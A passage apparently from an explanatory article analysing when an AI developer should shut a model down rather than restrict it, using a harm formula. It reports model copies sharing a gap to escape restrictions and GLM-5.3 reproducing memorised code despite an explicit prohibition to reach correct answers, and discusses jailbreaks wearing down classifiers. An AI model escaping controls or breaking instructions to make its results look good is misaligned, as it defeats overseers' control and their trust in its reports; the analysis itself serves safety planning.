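The formula works best for harms that are frequent and limited, such as spam. For a possible catastrophe, H is the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability, which nobody knows. Suppose a disaster would cause harm of 1,000,000. In the original example, the partial restriction is better if the probability is one in 1,000, which makes H 1,000, but the shutdown is better if it is one in 100, which makes H 10,000. Expert guesses about the probability of an unprecedented attack could easily differ by a factor of ten.

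Averaging also treats a guaranteed loss of 1,000 as equal to a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000. A society may recover from the smaller loss but not the larger one, and a developer can reverse a shutdown but not a pandemic. For harms like these, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable risk first, then use the formula only to choose among measures that stay below it.

The value of b is also easy to overestimate. A classifier that blocks 95% of attempts prevents less than 95% of the harm if an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. With 20 independent attempts, the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20). That would make b 0.36 and lower the threshold for a shutdown from 2,640 to about 206, unless the developer noticed the repeated attempts and closed the account.

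Attackers also learn to get around restrictions, so b can fall over time. With H at 1,000 and s at 0.25, the partial restriction is the better choice only while b is above about 0.87. If b started at 0.95 and fell by five percentage points a month, it would be below that threshold by the end of the second month. Retraining the classifier can raise b again, so a short shutdown during repairs may be right even when a permanent one would not be. However, the developer may overestimate b if some jailbreaks go unnoticed.

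The result also depends on who does the calculation. For a company, losing V means losing revenue, while much of H falls on people who may never have used the service. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm would keep the restricted service running until H reached 26,400.

The formula is least reliable for a misaligned model. It assumes that harmful use comes from people, some of whom go elsewhere when the developer blocks them. If the model itself causes the harm, no blocked user looks for a substitute, so s is close to zero and a shutdown prevents almost all of the harm.

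The restriction may also fail for every copy of the model at once. If one copy finds a gap and shares it, as OpenAI's agents shared theirs in July, every copy can use it. A model's failure to escape in 95% of tests therefore does not justify setting b at 0.95. In the worst case b falls to zero, and with V, c and f unchanged, a shutdown is the better choice once H exceeds 99.

Developers cannot rely on telling the model to respect the restriction. In another set of tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from reproducing memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the correct answers. A developer that checked only the answers would have concluded that the model was doing well.
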